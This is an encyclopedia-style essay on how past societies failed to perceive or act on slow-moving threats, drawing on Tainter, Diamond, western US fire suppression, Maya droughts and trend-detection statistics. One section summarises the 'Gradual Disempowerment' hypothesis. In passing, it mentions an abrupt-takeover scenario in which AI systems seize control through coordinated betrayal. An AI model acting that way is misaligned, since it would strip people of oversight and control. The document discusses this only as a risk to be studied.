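# Historical societies that failed to perceive or act on slow-moving threats

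## Two accounts of why societies fail to respond

Societal collapse is the large-scale breakdown of a society's government, economy or population. Standard examples are the Western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of the southern lowlands and the palace kingdoms of Mycenaean Greece. Some explanations involve a single event, such as an earthquake or an invasion. Others involve problems that had been growing for generations, such as worn-out soil, shrinking forest and the rising cost of government, which raises the question of why people who lived with these problems for so long did not deal with them.

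The archaeologist Joseph Tainter and the geographer Jared Diamond have given two well-known accounts. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter looked for one general explanation that would cover both empires and small farming societies. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), a lecture he later expanded into a chapter of his book *Collapse* (2005), Diamond asked at what point groups go wrong when they make decisions. He called Tainter's book the most cited work on the subject but disagreed with it.

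### Slow-moving threats and sudden shocks

A slow-moving threat is a harm that builds over years or generations, each step small compared with normal variation. The silver coinage of the Roman Empire is an example. Emperors who ran short of money mixed more base metal into the denarius, the standard silver coin, so its silver content is a rough gauge of the strain on the treasury. According to figures that Tainter reproduces, the silver content fell from 85.4 per cent under Trajan (98–117) to 72.2 per cent under Commodus (180–192). In between, it never dropped by more than about four points from one emperor to the next. Yet the coins of three short-lived emperors in the civil wars of 68–69 had ranged from 86.1 to 98.2 per cent. Someone who compared each reign with the one before it would have found a change much smaller than those the empire had already been through.

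An invasion is easier to recognize than a slow-moving threat. In 771 BC, for example, the last ruler of the Western Chou, the dynasty that then held northern China together, died in battle, and northern attackers sacked his capital, Hao. But slow trouble and sudden shock often come together, and they did here. The Chou royal house had begun to lose power as early as 934 BC, more than 160 years before the sack, and regional lords had stopped meeting their obligations to the court. The date on which a society falls is therefore a poor guide to how long the cause had been at work.

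### What counts as a collapse

Tainter defines collapse as "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here means the number of distinct parts, roles, ranks and rules a society maintains. Tainter cites an estimate that a hunter-gatherer society contains a few dozen distinct social roles and identities, while an industrial society may contain more than a million. "Established" means that the society had kept its level of complexity, or had been developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, which excludes the short-lived Carolingian empire. "Rapid" means within a few decades. Because complexity is a matter of degree, a group of villages that loses its chief and goes back to feuding has collapsed in Tainter's sense, just as Rome did.

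In his 2005 book, Diamond defines collapse more broadly, as a drastic and lasting fall in either population or complexity over a large area.

The Irish famine that followed the potato blight of 1845 counts as a collapse under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's, because, as Tainter points out, Ireland's political and social organisation did not break down. Tainter mentions the famine because another scholar had compared it to the end of the Maya cities, claiming that half of Ireland's four million people died or emigrated. Those numbers are rough, since the censuses counted about 8.2 million people in 1841 and 6.6 million in 1851, but the loss was huge and the population kept falling for decades.

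The definitions also treat speed differently. The Byzantine and Ottoman empires lost territory bit by bit, and Tainter does not count either decline as a collapse. Each time one of them weakened, a neighbour took over and governed the lost land, so complexity never dropped suddenly. He concludes that collapse can happen only where no competitor is strong enough to take over. Diamond sets no such condition. Tainter's list of collapses may therefore leave out cases where a slow threat led to a slow decline.

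Other scholars object to both measures. According to Savage Minds' *questioning collapse* (2010), a review on an anthropology blog, contributors to a critical volume on Diamond's work argue that a society's continuity involves more than its population size and social complexity. Tainter had already noted a version of this objection in 1988, that art styles and literary traditions often survive the loss of a central government, but he kept his definition political.

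### The four failures

Diamond gave his lecture at the Rockefeller University in New York in March 2003. He had been teaching a course on past collapses, and his students wanted to know how the people of Easter Island could have cut down all the trees on which they depended. What, they asked, did the islanders say as they felled the last palm? Diamond answered with a sequence of four failures:

1. A group may fail to anticipate a problem, because it has no experience of anything like it, has forgotten the experience it had, or relies on a misleading comparison with something familiar.
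2. It may fail to perceive a problem that has already arrived, for example because ordinary ups and downs hide a slow trend.
3. It may perceive the problem and fail even to try to solve it, often because some of its members gain from leaving things as they are.
4. It may try to solve the problem and fail, because the problem is too hard or because the effort is too small and comes too late.

Chapter 14 of the 2005 book has the same title as the lecture. A class outline of the chapter, Carleton College's *Why do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2005), opens with the same failures in the same order and gives the same causes for failing to anticipate and perceive. Porter (2006), however, lists five reasons "in no particular order" in *Reading Notes for Collapse (Ch. 14)*.

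The order is still useful, because the remedy depends on where the response breaks down. People who do not perceive a problem need better records or measurement, and new incentives for their rulers will do little. More measurement will not help if the rulers already see the problem and profit from it.

Diamond calls the categories "somewhat fuzzily delineated", and one of his own examples fits two of them. He classes the forest fires of the American West as a failure to anticipate. Settlers from wetter regions put out every small fire, dead wood piled up, and the fires that eventually broke out were enormous. But the United States Forest Service took about a hundred years to recognise the problem, and the wood was already on the ground for most of that time, so this was as much a failure to perceive as a failure to anticipate. Diamond also does not think that failure is the rule. He lists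 the Inca Empire, the New Guinea highlanders, eighteenth-century Japan, nineteenth-century Germany and the chiefdom of Tonga as societies that saw the danger of losing their forests and managed them successfully.

### Tainter's theory

Tainter argues that societies do respond to their problems, by becoming more complex (more officials, more specialists, bigger armies, more intensive farming). The population has to supply the energy and labour for every addition. The benefits are large at first, but people use the easiest and most general solutions first, so after a certain point the marginal return falls and each extra unit of energy and labour brings less extra benefit. A society in that position has little in reserve against a major stress, gives its members less and less reason to support it, and becomes increasingly likely to collapse.

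### Would administrators sit and watch?

Tainter arrived at this theory after reviewing the existing ones at length. One popular group of theories attributes collapse to the loss of a resource, as when a society exhausts its soil or the climate dries. Tainter found it strange that their supporters must assume societies "sit by and watch the encroaching weakness without taking corrective actions". Complex societies have officials who collect information, issue orders and pool supplies, and he suggested that coping with bad conditions may be one of the things they do best. He wrote that when members or administrators can see a resource deteriorating, it seems most reasonable to assume that they take some rational steps. He called it a leap of faith to assume that they stay idle in the face of disaster.

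Diamond quoted this passage in 2003 and replied bluntly that it was now clear these societies had made such mistakes. Easter Island was his leading case, though archaeologists dispute what happened there. He repeated the charge in the 2005 book. In his preview of chapter 14, in RealKM's *Collapse*, he attributes Tainter's dismissal to surprise that any society could overlook such a danger.

Diamond made the quotation by joining sentences from two paragraphs of Tainter's book and reversing their order. In the passage between them, Tainter grants that an environment may deteriorate beyond anything a society's existing arrangements can overcome. He asks anyone who claims this to supply evidence on climate, population, harvests, the needs of the people and the state, and their capacity to adapt. Diamond also left out Tainter's conclusion that if a society cannot deal with depletion, "the truly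 interesting questions revolve around the society, not the resource". So Diamond overstates Tainter's position when he reports him as holding that environmental mismanagement could not possibly have caused the ancient collapses. Tainter praised Thorkild Jacobsen and Robert Adams's account, in which Mesopotamian states irrigated so heavily that salt ruined the fields, as among the best explanations of collapse that anyone had offered.

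Diamond's criticism still exposes a weakness in Tainter's account. Tainter's assumption applies only once the decline "becomes apparent", so it leaves out every case in which people failed to anticipate or perceive the problem. He presumes that officials then act rationally, but he does not test this. Tainter also objected that blaming collapse on unwise elites explains little without specifying the conditions under which elites act wisely or unwisely. Diamond tries to identify those conditions in much of his discussion of failing to try. He argues that rulers are more likely to leave a problem alone when they can escape the harm their decisions cause.

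After the book came out, Tainter continued the argument with a response in *Current Anthropology*, *Perspective on Diamond's "Collapse"* (2005), and later a long review article pointedly subtitled "How Authors Choose to Fail or Succeed". Savage Minds' *Collapse* (2009), a notice by an anthropologist who admitted never getting very far into Diamond's book, called the review article useful and even-handed.

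### How the two accounts fit together

Diamond and Tainter agree that the loss of a resource does not explain a collapse unless the society's response is also explained. Tainter cites one historian who blamed the fall of Rome partly on deforestation, and another who showed that a shortage of wood in England pushed people towards coal and so helped to bring on the Industrial Revolution. Diamond's examples of Japan and Germany, which responded to deforestation by managing their forests, lead to the same conclusion.

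Tainter's theory can fit into Diamond's sequence as an account of how people try to solve a problem and fail. Diamond says little about this in the lecture, mentioning only weeds in Montana with roots too deep to pull up and a Tasmanian government that dithered over an outbreak of foxes. Tainter describes a process in which solving one problem after another uses up the resources needed to solve the next.

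Tainter's theory also gives a reason to be careful with the label "failing to try". Rulers who see a danger and do nothing may be protecting their own interests, as Diamond suggests, or they may lack the resources to act. Tainter notes that a society already getting poor returns on its efforts may be unable to pay for the economic development that other societies use to meet a shortage. When the only evidence is ruins and a few inscriptions from a thousand years ago, it can be hard to tell which explanation applies.

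Diamond and Tainter still disagree about whether collapse is a failure. Diamond treats it as the result of bad decisions. Tainter objects to the idea of a "failure to adapt" because it assumes that complex societies are better than simple ones. He argues that when a population pays heavily for a government that gives it little back, collapse may be an economical and appropriate adjustment. Whether a collapse counts as a failure therefore depends partly on whose losses are counted, and a tax-paying farmer and a court official could judge the same collapse differently.

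### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their roles in each. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues contrast it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with the more familiar scenario of abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control through a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated betrayal.

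The process they describe would be a slow-moving threat. In its milder version, it could even come with strong economic growth and apparent prosperity, which would hide the shift in who decides what the economy produces. They ask, "wouldn't humans notice what's happening and coordinate to stop it?" and answer "Not necessarily", because pressure on one part of society spreads to the other parts that might have held it back.

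Whether people would notice a slow-moving threat and coordinate to stop it is close to the question that Diamond's students asked about Easter Island. Tainter raised a version of the same objection when he doubted that administrators would sit idle. The question has three parts: whether people perceive the problem, whether they try to stop it together, and whether they succeed. Past societies offer evidence on each part, but all of them differed in at least one respect from the case that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because their rulers needed the labour of the people they ruled.

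## Failing to anticipate a threat

Diamond gives three reasons why groups fail to anticipate a problem, each with an example: they have no experience of it (forest fires in the western United States), they have forgotten their experience of it (drought among the Maya), or they rely on a misleading comparison (soil erosion in Norse Iceland). He implies that in each case the people could not have known better. This is easiest to check for the American fires, because the foresters who made the decisions published their arguments.

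### No prior experience: fire in the American West

Diamond argues that the settlers who put out every small fire could not anticipate the build-up of fuel, because dead wood rots away in the wetter forests they knew. In dry pine forests, small fires used to burn off the litter every few years without killing most of the big trees. Without those fires, litter builds up and young trees crowd in beneath the old ones, so a later fire can climb from the ground into the treetops. The Forest Service, the federal agency that manages the national forests, nevertheless adopted a rule that every fire be out by 10 a.m. the day after it was reported.

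Diamond overstates two points. He says fires on this giant scale are unknown in the eastern United States, but an 1871 fire at Peshtigo, Wisconsin, killed about 1,500 people and burned more than a million acres, according to Fire Management Today (2023), the Forest Service's magazine. He also calls the 10 a.m. rule the agency's motto for nearly a century, but the agency adopted it in 1935 and, as the Los Angeles news site LAist reports, abandoned it in 1978.

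His main claim is that the settlers had no experience of the fuel problem. That was true when they arrived, but Native Americans did have such experience, having set fires in these forests for centuries. According to Fire Management Today, in the late 1970s Steve Barrett, a graduate student at the University of Montana, compared fire scars on trees in places where Native peoples had gathered with scars in similar but more remote places. He found about half as many fires in the remote ones.

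Some of the newcomers copied the practice. Timber owners in northern California set low fires in suitable weather to clear the litter, a method then called "light burning" and now called prescribed burning. Arno (2017) points out in *Slow Awakening* that its supporters were arguing for it in print by the 1880s, before the Forest Service existed. PBS SoCal's *How Forest Burning Could Have Become Federal Policy* quotes a California forester who wrote in 1904 that white settlers had come to see fire as part of the forest, "and a beneficial part at that".

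The founders of the Forest Service had also seen that some forests depended on fire. Gifford Pinchot, its first chief, observed in *National Geographic* in 1899 that the great Douglas-fir forests of western Washington owed their existence to fire. Without it, smaller and less valuable hemlocks would have replaced the firs. He still wanted foresters to keep fire under control.

### Why foresters rejected light burning

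The dispute grew much sharper in 1910. In August the timber owner George Hoxie called in *Sunset* magazine for a government programme of light burning throughout California's forests. He warned that people must make fire their servant or it would become their master. That same month the Big Burn swept across 3 million acres of the northern Rockies, and the agency's leaders concluded that they needed more men and money to fight fires. Few people understood that the fire had mostly burned wetter types of forest, which are more prone to severe fire than most Californian forests.

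That October, Pinchot's successor, Henry Graves, visited the land of T. B. Walker, a lumber company owner who burned the litter under his pines after the first autumn rains. According to Arno, Graves did not deny that the method worked but objected that it killed seedlings and saplings. The method was also risky, since one of Walker's fires had escaped earlier that year and burned 33,000 acres.

Arno is a retired Forest Service researcher who favours prescribed burning, and his history takes the side of the burners. But the writings of their opponents confirm that the opponents knew the argument for burning. Aldo Leopold, who later became famous as a conservationist, was a Forest Service forester when he attacked light burning in *"Piute Forestry" vs. Forest Fire Prevention* (1920). The title was a jibe at the Paiute, a Native American people. Leopold conceded that some forests survive frequent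 light fires, but objected that the fires kill seedlings, destroy the humus in the soil and scar the trunks so that rot gets in, which leaves less timber and forage. He dismissed as absurd the idea that Native Americans had burned with conservation in mind, claiming that they did it to confuse game. As evidence that keeping fire out was working, he reported seedling counts of up to 400,000 an acre.

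The foresters also predicted that the build-up of fuel would correct itself. In the 1911 pamphlet *Light Burning in California Forests*, opponents of burning admitted that thickets of young pine were dangerous, but they expected the trees to lose their lower branches as they grew and to shade out the brush beneath them, "leaving the ground clean". Instead, small and medium-sized trees multiplied in many western forests, often to a hundred times as many trees per acre as in the late 1800s, and fires could climb them into the treetops.

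Forest Service researchers even had a record of how often these forests used to burn. For *Fire and the Forest* (1925), Show and Kotok studied fire scars on thousands of Californian trees, dating each scar by the growth rings that had formed over it. They found that bad fire years had come every eight years on average since 1685. They reasoned that many of the fires must have been light surface fires, because the forest had survived them. Yet they concluded that every fire wore the forest down a little further. They estimated that the virgin forest held less than half the timber the land could carry, and welcomed the young trees that had sprung up since fire protection began. They were comparing the forest with an ideal timber stand, so they saw its openness as damage.

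Nobody in 1910 had a long experiment that could settle whether light burning was useful. Harold Biswell, who later studied controlled burning in California, cites a 1923 committee report that found it not useful at the time, and he knew of very few other studies in the state. But the Forest Service had a chance to learn more. According to Fire Management Today, Walker donated $100,000 for the Forest Service and Yale's forestry school to test light burning, and the recipients apparently spent the money on other things.

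### The 10 a.m. rule

In *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service* (1944), Earl Loveridge, an assistant chief of the Forest Service, explained that the rule originated as what he regarded as the correction of an earlier failure to anticipate. Although the agency opposed deliberate burning, its local managers had little money and often let fires burn in remote country that they considered worthless. According to Loveridge, the people who set this policy seem to have counted on a run of wet years continuing. The weather turned dry around 1917. Fires in the western regions burned about 353,000 acres a year in 1911–1916 and about 980,000 acres a year in six bad years between 1919 and 1934.

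From 1926 to 1930 the agency also ran a trial in the Southwest, where foresters tried to put out every fire quickly, whatever the value of the land around it. The area burned fell from an average of 18,146 acres a year in the previous five years to 6,290, and the cost of fighting fires fell slightly, from $57,814 to $55,125 a year, even though, according to Loveridge, the weather was harsher during the trial. In April 1935 the agency's regional foresters and research directors voted unanimously for the new policy, and in May the chief ordered a quick and forceful attack on every fire, however remote, whenever the weather might make it dangerous. Crews that failed to control a fire in the first work period were to try to control it by ten o'clock the next morning and, if that failed, by ten o'clock the morning after.

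The foresters did look at evidence, but the trial could not reveal the threat. It lasted five years, less than the average gap between bad fire years that Show and Kotok had found in California. It also measured acres and dollars, not the fuel left on the ground. For a slow-moving threat, a short trial can be worse than none because it shows the benefit but ends before the harm appears.

By then the agency had also begun to hold back evidence against its policy. H. H. Chapman of Yale had found that burning southern pine forests every few years kept down flammable undergrowth and let longleaf pine seedlings grow large enough to survive fire. Arno reports that the agency's leaders feared that allowing burning in the South would embolden supporters of the practice in the West, so they suppressed and censored findings that favoured burning while quietly letting southern foresters burn. They approved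 the practice in the South in December 1943 but did not accept it in the West until the late 1970s.

Harold Weaver, a forester with the Indian Service, made the case for fire in western pine forests in January 1943. Most of the old pines he examined had survived fires at intervals of 5 to 25 years, and he found dense thickets of stunted trees where there had been no fire for a long time. The journal printed his article with an unusual notice that the views were his alone. According to Smith's *From Research to Policy* (2014), the idea met such resistance because the Forest Service had staked its reputation, and at one point its existence, on fighting fires, and most of its staff thought it heretical to let one burn.

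American fire policy is therefore a poor example of an unforeseeable threat. The foresters had heard the warning, but they rejected it because they wanted more timber, distrusted the people who gave it and had built their organisation around putting fires out. Accepting the warning did not settle the matter permanently, either. The Nevada Independent's *Full fire suppression by 10 a.m. Outdated rule returns — sort of* reports that the current Forest Service chief, Tom Schultz, has assured Congress that "every fire has a full-suppression strategy".

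### Forgotten experience: drought and the Maya

Diamond gives the lowland Maya as an example of forgotten experience. He says they succumbed to a drought around AD 800, and that Maya droughts recur every 208 years, with the previous one in 592. The Maya could write, but they recorded the conquests of kings, not droughts, so nobody in 800 knew about the drought of 592.

This argument works only if serious drought was so rare that people needed written records to know about it. Climate records suggest that it was much more common. The most precise record comes from a stalagmite in a cave in north-west Yucatán, which James, Carolin and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Classic Maya response to multiyear seasonal droughts in Northwest Yucatán, Mexico*. The stalagmite added a visible layer about a millimetre thick each year, so they could count the years like tree rings. They matched the count to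 calendar years using 15 uranium-thorium ages, which rely on the known rate at which uranium trapped in the mineral decays into thorium. The resulting dates for 871 to 1021 are accurate to within about six years.

James and colleagues then measured the proportion of oxygen-18, a heavier form of oxygen, in about twelve samples from each layer. Measurements of modern rain and cave water in the region show that this proportion rises in dry weather. They defined an extreme drought as three or more years in a row in which the wet season was unusually dry, and found eight in 150 years, or roughly one every 19 years. The longest lasted 13 years, from about 929 to 942, compared with ten years for the longest drought in the region's written records for 1500 to 1900.

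The stalagmite is a limited test of Diamond's claim because its usable record begins about 70 years after his date, comes from a drier part of the peninsula than the southern cities, and covers an unusually dry period. *Decline in seasonal predictability potentially destabilized Classic Maya societies* (Braun, Breitenbach and colleagues, 2023) fills some of the gap with a 1,600-year rainfall reconstruction from a cave in Belize. The study found severe drought and increasingly unpredictable rain between 700 and 800, when Maya political institutions first began to break up. If this is right, the Maya of 800 did not have to remember 592, because the drought years had come within their own lifetimes or those of their parents and grandparents.

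A 208-year cycle could still exist as a slow swing between wetter and drier centuries. But Diamond's two dates are exactly 208 years apart, so they only repeat the cycle's length and cannot confirm it. Even if the cycle is real, droughts could still occur between its peaks, and the eight droughts in the stalagmite all fall within less than one cycle.

The lack of references to failed harvests in surviving Maya writing is also weak evidence that the Maya did not anticipate them. Most of that writing is carved in stone, and rulers were unlikely to record a failed harvest on their monuments. The Maya also wrote books, but nearly all of them are lost.

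Maya communities in the Puuc hills of northern Yucatán, where the land is fertile but has no accessible permanent water, stored rain in reservoirs and cisterns. This does not prove that they expected droughts of several years, because the region has a dry season every year. But James and colleagues list irrigation and hardier crops such as manioc among other Maya defences against drought, and they argue that such measures worked until a drought became too severe or too long for the stores to make up for the missing harvests. They cite an estimate that several years without normal rain would cut the range of available edible plants by 89 per cent.

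Neighbouring cities also fared differently. At Uxmal, the Puuc capital, the last dated inscription is from 907, and archaeologists estimate that its political system ended around 950, shortly after the 13-year drought. Chichén Itzá, roughly 130 kilometres to the east, recovered and flourished into the late 900s. James and colleagues suggest that it drew on tribute from a large territory and perhaps on traded maize. The dates at both sites are uncertain, and archaeologists still debate how much climate contributed to the decline. But if forgetting had been the main problem, it is unclear why it would have ruined one city and not the other. The contrast is easier to explain if the cities differed in what they could do about a drought, so this is mostly a case of trying to solve a problem and failing.

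The failure to anticipate drought was partly excusable. Braun and colleagues emphasise that the rains became harder to predict from year to year. Farmers choosing a planting date could know that droughts happened without being able to know when the next would come. The 13-year drought may also have been longer than any they had prepared for. In both cases past experience was a poor guide, however well people remembered it.

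Some of Diamond's own examples weaken the link between writing and memory. After a severe drought in the 1960s, the people of Tucson, Arizona, swore to manage their water better, but within a decade or two they were building golf courses again, even though the city had plenty of records. Residents may have forgotten the drought, or they may have remembered it and built the courses anyway, which would be a failure to act rather than to anticipate.

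### False analogy: Iceland's soil

Norse settlers began to arrive in Iceland around 871. Diamond says they came from a country where glaciers had ground up heavy clay soils that stay in place when people clear the plants. Icelandic soil is largely windblown volcanic ash, which he compares to talcum powder. The settlers cleared the forest for pasture, as they would have done at home, and the wind carried the exposed soil away. Diamond claims half of Iceland's topsoil ended up in the ocean within a few generations.

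The mechanism is plausible, and the mistake is easy to understand because a settler looking at a wooded slope sees trees and grass, and the weight of the soil matters only after that cover is gone. However, Diamond gives no source or measurement for the figure of one half, so it should count as his claim rather than an established quantity.

The false analogy he describes explains how the erosion began but not why it continued for generations. The first settlers had only Norway to go by, but their grandchildren had grown up in Iceland and could judge the effects of clearing and grazing from the bare ground where there had been pasture. If they carried on as before, they either failed to recognise the trend, which can be hard while it is under way, or recognised it and found no acceptable way to stop.

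Reasoning by false analogy is better documented among American foresters. Pinchot studied forestry in France and Germany, where native forests had largely disappeared and foresters mostly planted new trees on bare land. Arno argues that this model did not suit American forests that periodic fires had maintained for thousands of years. When Graves and Leopold objected to the loss of seedlings to fire, they judged a dry pine forest as if it were a plantation.

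The 10 a.m. rule drew on a comparison between fighting fires and inspecting an anchor chain. Loveridge traces it to William Greeley, the chief forester in 1926, who remembered watching a sailor on a troopship tap every link of the chain with a hammer each time the crew raised the anchor. The captain had told him that centuries of experience had taught ship masters never to take chances with the chain. Greeley thought fires should be treated the same way, and the reasons given for the new policy at the 1935 meeting included his comparison. But tapping a link doesn't change the chain, whereas putting out a fire leaves unburned fuel in the forest for the next one.

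In both comparisons, people matched visible features and missed a difference in how the two things behave over time. Anyone who uses earlier automation to predict the effects of AI runs the same risk.

### How often could people not have known?

Failing to anticipate a threat is easiest to excuse at the beginning. The first Norse farmers in Iceland and the first eastern settlers in Montana probably had no way to anticipate the harm, and Maya farmers could not have predicted when a drought would come. The excuse weakens with every decade because a slow-moving threat produces more evidence as it grows. By 1943, Weaver could see the thickets that, according to the 1911 pamphlet, would thin out on their own.

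Whether a society "knew" about a threat also depends on whose knowledge counts. The people who understood fire in the western forests included Native Americans whom the government had pushed onto reservations, timber owners whom the foresters suspected of profiteering, and a few foresters whose superiors did not want to listen, but none of them made the rules. Diamond treats a society as a single group that either has the relevant experience or lacks it. In this case, the only one with enough surviving documents to check, part of the society had the experience and the officials in charge had reasons to ignore it.

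## Failing to perceive a threat already present

Lack of experience doesn't explain why a group misses a problem that has already arrived, because there is now something to see. Diamond offers three other explanations. The problem's origin may be invisible, normal fluctuations may hide a slow trend, or the people in charge may be too far from the damage to notice it. He thinks slow trends cause more trouble than invisible origins. Simple arithmetic can estimate how long a careful observer would need to detect a slow trend.

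### Invisible origins

Diamond's example of a problem with an invisible origin is nutrient-poor soil. In Australia, on the Polynesian island of Mangareva and in parts of the American Southwest, rain had washed most of the nutrients out of the soil before anyone farmed it. The land looked lush because the remaining nutrients were in the plants. Settlers who cleared the vegetation removed most of these nutrients too, and their crops soon used up the rest. Nobody could measure soil nutrients before modern chemistry, so Diamond concludes that the first colonists had no way to perceive the problem.

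But only the cause was invisible to the settlers. By Diamond's account, their farming failed rapidly, so they would have known within a few harvests that something was wrong. An invisible cause is more dangerous when the harm also takes generations to appear. The standard example is salt in the irrigated fields of southern Mesopotamia, the plain of the lower Tigris and Euphrates in what is now Iraq.

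River water carries a little dissolved salt. When farmers irrigate flat land that drains badly, the groundwater rises until the soil can draw it to the surface, where it evaporates and leaves the salt behind. In *Salt and Silt in Ancient Mesopotamian Agriculture* (1958), Jacobsen and Adams traced the damage through the shift from wheat to barley, which tolerates salt better. The two were about equally common around 3500 BC, but a thousand years later wheat made up only about a sixth of the crop, and by about 1700 BC farmers in the south had given it up. Jacobsen and Adams also calculated that yields fell from about 2,500 litres of grain per hectare around 2400 BC to about 900 around 1700 BC.

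That is an average loss of about 0.1 per cent of the original yield each year, far too little to notice from one harvest to the next. But the salt itself was visible, and ancient surveyors recorded patches of it in temple fields. Jacobsen and Adams used these records as part of their evidence. Some fields that were free of salt in the older records had patches of it about 300 years later. Officials therefore knew that some land was salty, but they may have missed that the salt was spreading, because noticing this required comparing surveys made centuries apart.

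In *Salt, Seed, and Yields in Sumerian Agriculture* (1985), Marvin Powell rejected the whole account of progressive decline. He disputed Jacobsen and Adams's interpretation of the yields and argued that Sumerian farmers understood salt and controlled it by resting their fields and flushing the soil with water. Mesopotamia is a poor example of people who could not see what was happening to their land, because either Jacobsen and Adams are right and the administrators had the evidence in their own archives, or Powell is right and there was no steadily growing threat to miss.

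### How long noise can hide a trend

Diamond's main example of a slow trend is global warming. Temperatures swing by several degrees from one summer to the next, which makes a small steady rise hard to see. The published text of his lecture gives the rise as 0.17 degrees a year, which must be a slip for 0.17 degrees a decade, close to the measured rate since the 1970s.

Suppose someone keeps a yearly record of temperature, rainfall or harvests. The underlying level changes by ω each year, and random variation with a standard deviation of σ hides the change. The usual way to estimate the trend is to fit a straight line to the record. The standard error of the line's slope, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is σ divided by the square root of the sum of the years' squared distances from the middle of the record. For n years that sum is about n³/12, so the standard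 error is about σ√12/n^1.5. It shrinks quickly because each extra year both adds a measurement and lengthens the span.

By a common rule of thumb, a trend stands out when it is at least twice its standard error. Setting ω equal to 2σ√12/n^1.5 and solving for n gives the number of years this takes:

n = (2√12 · σ/ω)^(2/3)

With σ set to 1, so that the unit is the ordinary variation between years, the results are as follows.

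| Trend per year | Years until it stands out | Change in the average by then | Chance that a given year is worse than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 124 | 0.6 | 50.1% |
| 0.02 | 49 | 1.0 | 50.6% |
| 0.05 | 27 | 1.3 | 51.4% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 2.1 | 55.6% |

A trend ten times as fast as another stands out in less than a quarter of the time, but by then it has moved the average about twice as far, because a short record can reveal only a large change. Slow threats are easier to deal with in this respect, since a society with good records could detect one while the damage was small and still have decades to respond.

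Without records, a slow threat is much harder to detect, because people who compare each year with the one before learn almost nothing. When the trend is 0.02 standard deviations a year, conditions get worse in 50.6 per cent of years and better in 49.4 per cent, a difference too small for anyone to notice.

The table understates the waiting times. When the true trend is exactly twice its standard error, the estimate has only about an even chance of passing the test. The formula also assumes that each year's variation is independent of the last, but dry years tend to follow dry years. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.5, the wait for a trend of 0.02 grows from 49 years to about 71.

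The formula also shows why Diamond's slip matters. He imagines a summer three degrees warmer than the one before, then summers that are two degrees warmer, four cooler, one cooler and five warmer. Swings of that size imply a σ of about 2.3 degrees. A trend of 0.17 degrees a year would stand out after about 21 years, but one of 0.017 would take about 97, so a farmer who knew only the summers in one valley would not live long enough to identify it.

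### Creeping normalcy and landscape amnesia

Creeping normalcy is the shift in what people consider normal as conditions worsen in small steps. Diamond, who credits the term to politicians, applies it to slow trends hidden by noisy fluctuations, but the noise and the shift are separate problems. Noise limits what anyone can learn even from a complete record, whereas creeping normalcy changes the standard people use to judge the present, so it could mislead them even if conditions worsened smoothly.

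In his 2005 book, Diamond describes a related effect he calls landscape amnesia, in which people forget how different their surroundings looked decades ago. He spent two summers in Montana's Big Hole Basin in the 1950s, when snow lay on the mountains all summer. When he returned in 1998, the summer snow had almost gone. His friends who lived there were less aware of the change because they compared each summer with the previous few.

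A short memory can hide a trend permanently. If conditions vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1, someone who remembers only the last 20 years cannot detect a trend slower than about 0.08 a year, however long it lasts. A trend of 0.02 a year could continue for two centuries and move the average by four standard deviations, well beyond almost anything the first generation had seen, without standing out in any 20-year period.

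In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues measured how quickly people's sense of normal temperatures shifts. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, published between March 2014 and November 2016. They classed a post as being about the weather if it contained a word from a prepared list, and checked this method by hand on 6,000 posts. They then counted the weather posts in each county each week and compared that week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990.

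The test depended on differences between counties. Since the 1980s some had warmed and others had cooled, and the changes varied with the season. Two counties could therefore have equally unusual weather in the same week, although one had seen such weather for years and the other had not. Moore and colleagues controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

People posted more about weather that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect wore off. Where cold weeks had been about three degrees Celsius colder than in the 1980s for more than five years in a row, people no longer remarked on the cold. Posts about unusual heat in humid places declined even faster, although that estimate was less precise. Moore and colleagues concluded that people judge today's weather mainly against the weather of two to eight years ago, giving the most weight to the most recent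 of those years.

People might stop remarking on the weather because they have adapted and it no longer bothers them. To check, Moore and colleagues used software to score how positive or negative the wording was in all the posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. People had grown used to the weather without suffering less from it, which the researchers call a "boiling frog" effect, after the untrue story that a frog will stay in a pan of water if the water heats slowly enough.

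If people compare the present with conditions a fixed number of years ago, a steady change always seems the same size. Warming of 0.05 degrees a year, compared with conditions five years earlier, feels like a quarter of a degree whether it has lasted ten years or a hundred. Moore and colleagues applied their estimate of this moving standard to 40 simulations of the American climate up to 2100 under high emissions. The country warmed greatly in all of them, yet on average 26 per cent of years would have seemed cooler than expected.

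Twitter posts are an imperfect measure of perception, since a person may stop posting about the heat and still believe that the climate has changed. The result is also more precise for unusual cold than for unusual heat, and the effect of heat became smaller and very uncertain when Moore and colleagues included hot places with dry air. They studied only average temperatures, and suggest that people may find floods, fires and storms harder to get used to. Still, a shift in people's standard within about five years is much faster than the forgetting that Diamond described, since the same person can lose sight of a change without older witnesses having to die.

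### Temperature curves and frozen lakes

If memory is the problem, people should do better when they can see the whole record at once. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2025), Liu, Snell and colleagues tested whether the form of the record also matters.

In the main experiment, 799 Americans read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other half saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each winter over the same period. Liu and colleagues generated the graphs in pairs, so that the temperature record and the lake record had the same correlation with time. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

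People who saw the lake record gave an average rating of 7.5, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. They also thought the temperature had risen more (7.3 against 6.6), although they had seen no temperatures. The main difference held up in a repeat with 440 people and in a test with 301 people in which the temperature graph included a trend line. It also appeared with records from five real lakes (7.8 against 6.7).

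Liu and colleagues suspected that the lake record made a gradual change look sudden. They showed 398 people a graph and asked whether it contained a point where the pattern clearly changed. Every graph had a constant rate of change, but 73 per cent of those who saw a lake record said yes, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures. Those who said yes rated the effect of climate change higher.

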